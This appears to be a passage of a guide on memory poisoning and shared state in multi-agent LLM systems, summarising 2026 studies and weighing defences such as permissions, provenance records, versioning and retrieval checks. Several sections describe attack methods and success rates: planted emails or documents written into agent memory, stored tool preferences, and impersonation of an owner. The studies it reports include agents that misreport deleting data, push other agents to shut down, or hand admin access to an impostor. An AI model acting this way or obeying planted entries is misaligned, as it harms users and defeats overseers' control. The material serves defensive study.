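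According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an agent may write a bad entry in one turn and read it much later, in a scheduled task or after a restart, so a filter that examines one turn at a time can miss the connection. An agent with fewer permissions can also use a shared entry to influence one with more. The support agent can't pay refunds, but its note leads the refund agent to pay one, which makes the refund agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

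Models do sometimes disregard a false entry. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which tested 20 models, found that the models corrected false facts that conflicted with their knowledge from training. But training gives a model no knowledge of whether an employee made a promise on the phone last week.

### What deleting the note leaves behind

Suppose the support agent writes the note on Monday and the refund agent pays $80 that afternoon. On Thursday an employee discovers that nobody made the promise and deletes the note, but by then the note has had other effects.

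| What remains | What the company has to do |
| --- | --- |
| The customer has the $80 | Ask for it back or accept the loss |
| The accounts list a refund | Add a correcting entry |
| A summary of the customer's file mentions an approved refund | Rewrite the summary from the original records |
| The refund agent's memory holds the case as an example of a valid refund | Find and delete that entry too |
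| An open conversation still contains the note | End the conversation |

Agents do make extra copies. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested nine open-weight models on a malicious document that the agent saved to memory. Without a defence, four models saved it under more than one name in nearly every run. One of them stored the attacker's email address separately from the malicious rule, so deleting the rule would have left the address in memory.

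Deleting information from an agent's memory files can leave copies in its open conversations, which are easy to overlook. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with memory files, email accounts and shared chat channels. One agent, Ash, published a document that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash deleted the names from its memory files and said the record was gone. The names were still in its open conversation, and another researcher noticed the inconsistency.

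### Honest errors and conflicting writes

Shared state can cause errors without an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. When a colleague asks the same question about the calendar year, the agent applies the saved definition without mentioning it and gives the wrong number.

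Yang and colleagues wrote such local rules, each reasonable for the person who first used it. They tested them on an agent that queries hospital databases and on one that works in a shared Slack workspace, both running on GPT-4o. They paired each rule with tasks the agent could already do correctly. Once the rule was in the shared store, 57% to 71% of the results changed, depending on the data. The rate in an ordinary office is probably much lower, because the researchers picked tasks the rule could spoil.

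Agents can also overwrite each other's work. Suppose the support agent opens a customer's file to update a phone number, and an employee then changes the refund status from approved to refused. When the agent saves its whole copy of the file, it restores the old status. The standard database remedy is to give each row a version number and reject any change based on an outdated version. The company can also let agents add notes but not edit them. This preserves every note, but two notes may contradict each other, so the refund agent needs a fixed rule for which one to follow.

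### How much access an attacker needs

AgentPoison (2024), an early example of deliberate poisoning, used a few malicious entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base. Newer experiments report high success rates, but they differ in how the malicious entries get in.

The assumption most generous to the attacker is that they can write to the memory directly, perhaps after breaking into the system that holds it. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2026) added three false records to a memory with 300 genuine ones. The false records resembled a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy, and none of them told the agent which tool to use. The agent then had to choose between a safe tool, such as one that inspects a server's logs, and a hazardous one, such as one that shuts the server down. Across ten models and three benchmarks, agents chose the hazardous tool between 50.5% and 85.9%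 of the time on average.

In a smaller test where the attacker could only talk to the agent, the success rate was 9.9% lower on average. The attacker still knew how the memory software rewrites what it stores, which is realistic for open-source software but less so for a private system. The attack also weakened as genuine records filled the memory. With 2,000 of them, the agent chose the hazardous tool 43.1% of the time.

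*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines "memory control-flow attacks", in which a stored entry changes the tools an agent uses or their order. The attacker had no direct access to the memory but led the agent, through ordinary interaction, to save a preference for a risky tool. In new sessions with harmless tasks, agents using GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two common frameworks chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of tasks. In a separate test of the order of steps, such as an audit before a money transfer, they broke the safe order in 53% to 69% of tasks. With an empty or harmless memory, they did neither. The preference still had its effect after more than 30 rounds, and correcting the agent in conversation didn't remove it.

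These rates are less surprising given that this kind of memory is meant to make agents follow stored preferences. The danger is that one person's preference can affect someone else's tasks, so a company shouldn't let customers' conversations add to a memory that everybody shares.

An attacker may be able to poison an agent's memory without talking to it. In a demonstration from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a user asked an agent running on GPT-5.4 to summarise four unread emails. One was from an attacker, disguised as the user's note to self. The agent wrote the attacker's text into the user's permanent profile and summarised only the other three emails. The user saw nothing unusual, because the chat app didn't display changes to files.

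Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of planting works in *After the Attacker Leaves*. The attacker could only place text in material the agent reads, and tried to make the agent add a harmful task to a file it checks on a schedule. GPT-5.4 added the task in one of 30 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, in 28. In five later sessions, the agents carried out most of the tasks they had stored, with little or no decline over time. Training apparently has a large effect on whether an agent stores a harmful task, but much less on whether it carries out one already stored.

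Single-session tests can miss this risk. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents with low attack success rates in a single interaction were still vulnerable when the planted content took effect in a later one.

### Storing a rule and acting on it

Leong's experiment separated the two events more fully, using 29 model versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attacker could only place documents in a store that the agent searched. One document looked like a compliance memo and required the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, which made planting easier than if the attacker had needed to wait for such a request. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft of a status email.

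Of the 29 versions, 18 sent email to the attacker at least once, and seven did so in at least nine of ten runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the attacker's address but never emailed it in 40 runs each. Leong then changed the last request, supplying the content and asking the agent to send the email instead of only drafting it. The three models copied in the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. A stored rule that has done no harm so far may therefore still cause harm under a different request.

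The wording of the stored entry mattered too. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding rule in memory ended in a leak. In the other 23 runs, the memory held a warning, a demand for verification or no address, and none ended in a leak.

Leong also compared six defences on the nine open-weight models, which had all proved vulnerable in earlier screening. The most effective defence removed the tool that recalls stored entries. Leong calls this a memory sandbox, although it doesn't isolate a process. For the seven models with reproducible results, it cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to zero. The other five defences, which were filters and a warning in the agent's instructions, made no difference to those models.

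A follow-up with two OpenAI models originally suggested the opposite because of a bug in Leong's software. The software passed values to the memory tool in the wrong order, so the tool saved a label and discarded the attacker's rule. Undefended agents had nothing harmful to recall, so the attack almost never worked.

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence, with the bug | 0% | 0.9% |
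| No defence, after the fix | 100% | 100% |
| No recall tool | 0% | 74.7% |
| No recall tool and no document search | 0% | 0% |
| Recall tool available, but instructions forbid acting on remembered rules | 100% | 0% |

Removing the recall tool seemed to make GPT-5.1 far less safe when the result was compared with the faulty 0.9%. Leong withdrew that conclusion after finding the bug. The corrected comparison favours the defence, but Leong didn't repeat the tests without the recall tool, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

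Even without the recall tool, GPT-5.1 still leaked email because it searched the documents again and found the original memo. The same can happen if a company cleans an agent's memory but leaves the malicious document in the search index.

### Isolation when the store is outside the sandbox

Each of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on its own virtual machine. A researcher persuaded one agent, Ash, which belonged to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added invented holidays with rules for how agents should behave on them. Following these rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server when the researcher asked it to enforce a list of bans in the document. Ash shared the link with another agent without being asked.

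The virtual machine kept Ash's commands on a separate computer, as intended, but the constitution was on an outside website, and the agents met in a chat service that they all had to reach. Likewise, destroying the support agent's sandbox after every ticket removes any leftover files but not the refund note, which is in the customer database, where the company wants it to stay.

Isolation still helps here. If an agent can reach the store only through the tool server, an attacker who takes over the agent's process can't rewrite the database directly, which the main MemMorph results assume is possible. The attacker has to use the same limited tool as the agent.

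Companies can also divide the store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which an agent's memory returned other users' entries. Giving each user a separate store stopped this, and so did checking who owned each entry. Separate stores should also prevent the error about "last year", since one user's definition would no longer reach a colleague, but they would also keep useful lessons from spreading. Separation would not stop the refund note, because both agents legitimately work on the same customer's file, and the false entry benefits that customer.

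Agents with private memories can still infect one another through the work they exchange. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack in which an assistant copies poisoned content from its memory into a document, and another person's assistant reads the document and stores the content in its own memory.

How much one agent sees of another's input also affects whether an attack spreads. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a system in which one model call chose the actions of two robots. An instruction planted in one robot's observations affected the other in 60% to 100% of runs. Giving each robot its own call prevented the spread, even though the robots still shared a memory. Each condition had only about five runs, and separate calls didn't protect a robot whose own observations contained the instruction.

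### Permissions when the writer is authorised

The support agent has to write notes, so its write permission covers false notes as well as true ones. Permissions can still limit the actions a note can trigger.

Even with the narrow permissions described earlier, the refund agent could read "the customer was promised a refund" in a note and pay. To prevent that, the payment tool should ignore notes. It could pay only when the payment records show two charges for one order or an employee has set the approval field. The customer who really paid twice then gets her money without anyone having to trust the note, and the claim about a phone call goes to an employee.

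This depends on knowing who is making a change. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed in their existing channel because the account's ID was different. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files at the researcher's request, and reassigned administrative access. The harness could have compared the account ID with the owner's before allowing these changes in any channel.

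### Recording where an entry came from

With a record of origin, the refund agent could see that the promise is only a customer's claim. The tool server should attach this record, because a model that misreads a ticket can also mislabel its source. For the refund note, the record would list the agent, the ticket and the customer.

The record works unreliably if it is only more text for the model to read. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, the harness marked everything in memory as untrusted. Agents stored fewer harmful entries, but the label rarely changed what they did with an entry already in memory. The researchers also tried telling agents that they could edit their memory and challenge suspicious entries. The agents didn't correct or delete any over five later sessions.

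In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) found larger but easily reversed effects. Han assumes that an attacker has already installed a malicious tool and can write to the agent's memory. Without a warning, models went along with the tool in 90.6% of tests. A label that required them to inspect the tool's code first, and to refuse if they couldn't, reduced this to 9.4%. Adding a false memory that the user had approved the tool raised it to 61.7%, and stating that the memory was unverified lowered it to 4.4%. Models differed in whether they followed the label or the memory. Han regards such labels as an addition to permissions, sandboxing and human review.

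*From Storage to Steering* tested a more structured version. The harness stored the company's rules separately from users' preferences and told the model that the rules always took priority. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent still chose the risky tool.

| Model | LangChain, before and after | LlamaIndex, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% and 8.3% | 97.2% and 5.6% |
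| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% and 2.8% | 100% and 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% and 63.9% | 100% and 100% |

The defence nearly solved the problem for GPT-5 mini in both frameworks, but it made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash in LlamaIndex. It failed mainly because the model still had to apply the priority rule, and it sometimes treated a strongly worded preference as a rule. Software can apply the priority instead. For example, the payment tool could reject any approval whose recorded origin is a customer's ticket.

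Recording where an entry came from also doesn't show that it is true. The colleague who defined "last year" was a legitimate user, so that record would have made the entry look more reliable. The agent also needed to know that the definition applied only to that person's question.

### Checking entries on the way in and out

A company can check entries when an agent writes them. Yang and colleagues had a model remove local rules before anything entered the shared store. This reduced the share of changed results from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases. The hospital agent also stored the code behind its answers, where a rule can survive after the model has removed it from the text.

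In *From Storage to Steering*, summarising conversations before storing them helped somewhat, but the malicious preference still survived in 61% to 64% of cases, and the attack worked whenever it survived.

Checks at retrieval give the company a second chance to catch a bad entry, but how well they work depends on what the entry looks like. In Leong's tests, two small models missed the malicious compliance memo every time. Three much stronger models each recognised it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents, though Leong didn't test them inside a working agent. Against the MemMorph records, having a model audit the memory reduced the attack's success rate from 78.6% to 54.9%. A careful reader can recognise the memo as suspicious because it told the agent to send email to an outside address, whereas the MemMorph records were plausible statements about tools.

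The refund note is even harder to catch because nothing in its text is suspicious. The same sentence would be true for some customers and false for others, so verifying it requires evidence from outside the note, such as a call log.

Other agents can sometimes help check. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent refused a researcher's request to move a file and warned another agent that had agreed to it, and the two settled on a stricter policy. But in another case, two agents received an email alleging that an impostor controlled their owner's accounts. Both rejected it after asking the owner's chat account, which was one of the allegedly compromised accounts, and each took the other's agreement as support. Two agents that rely on the same source provide little more assurance than one. A second agent that reads the refund note would have the same problem unless it could also consult the call log.

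### Undoing what a bad entry caused

Versioning keeps earlier copies of an entry, so the company can restore the customer's file as it was before Monday. If it instead rolled the whole store back from Thursday to Monday, at 300 tickets a day and one note per ticket, it would lose about 900 notes, nearly all of them correct.

To remove only the damage, the store has to record which entries an agent read before writing each new one. An employee could then start from the false note and find the summary and the refund agent's memory that followed from it. This search will flag too much, because an agent reads many entries that don't influence what it writes, but it's far better than searching every file by hand.

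Ash's constitution shows a gap in this approach. The link in Ash's memory stayed the same while the linked document changed, so the memory file's history would have looked normal. Agents should save a fixed copy of an outside document, or the harness should refuse to load a version that nobody has approved.

Version history can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, so the check has to come before those actions. It's practical for a person to do it if software handles the clear cases. If 5% of the 300 daily tickets depend on a promise that isn't in any record, an employee has 15 claims to check each day, compared with 600 items if every reply and note needed approval.
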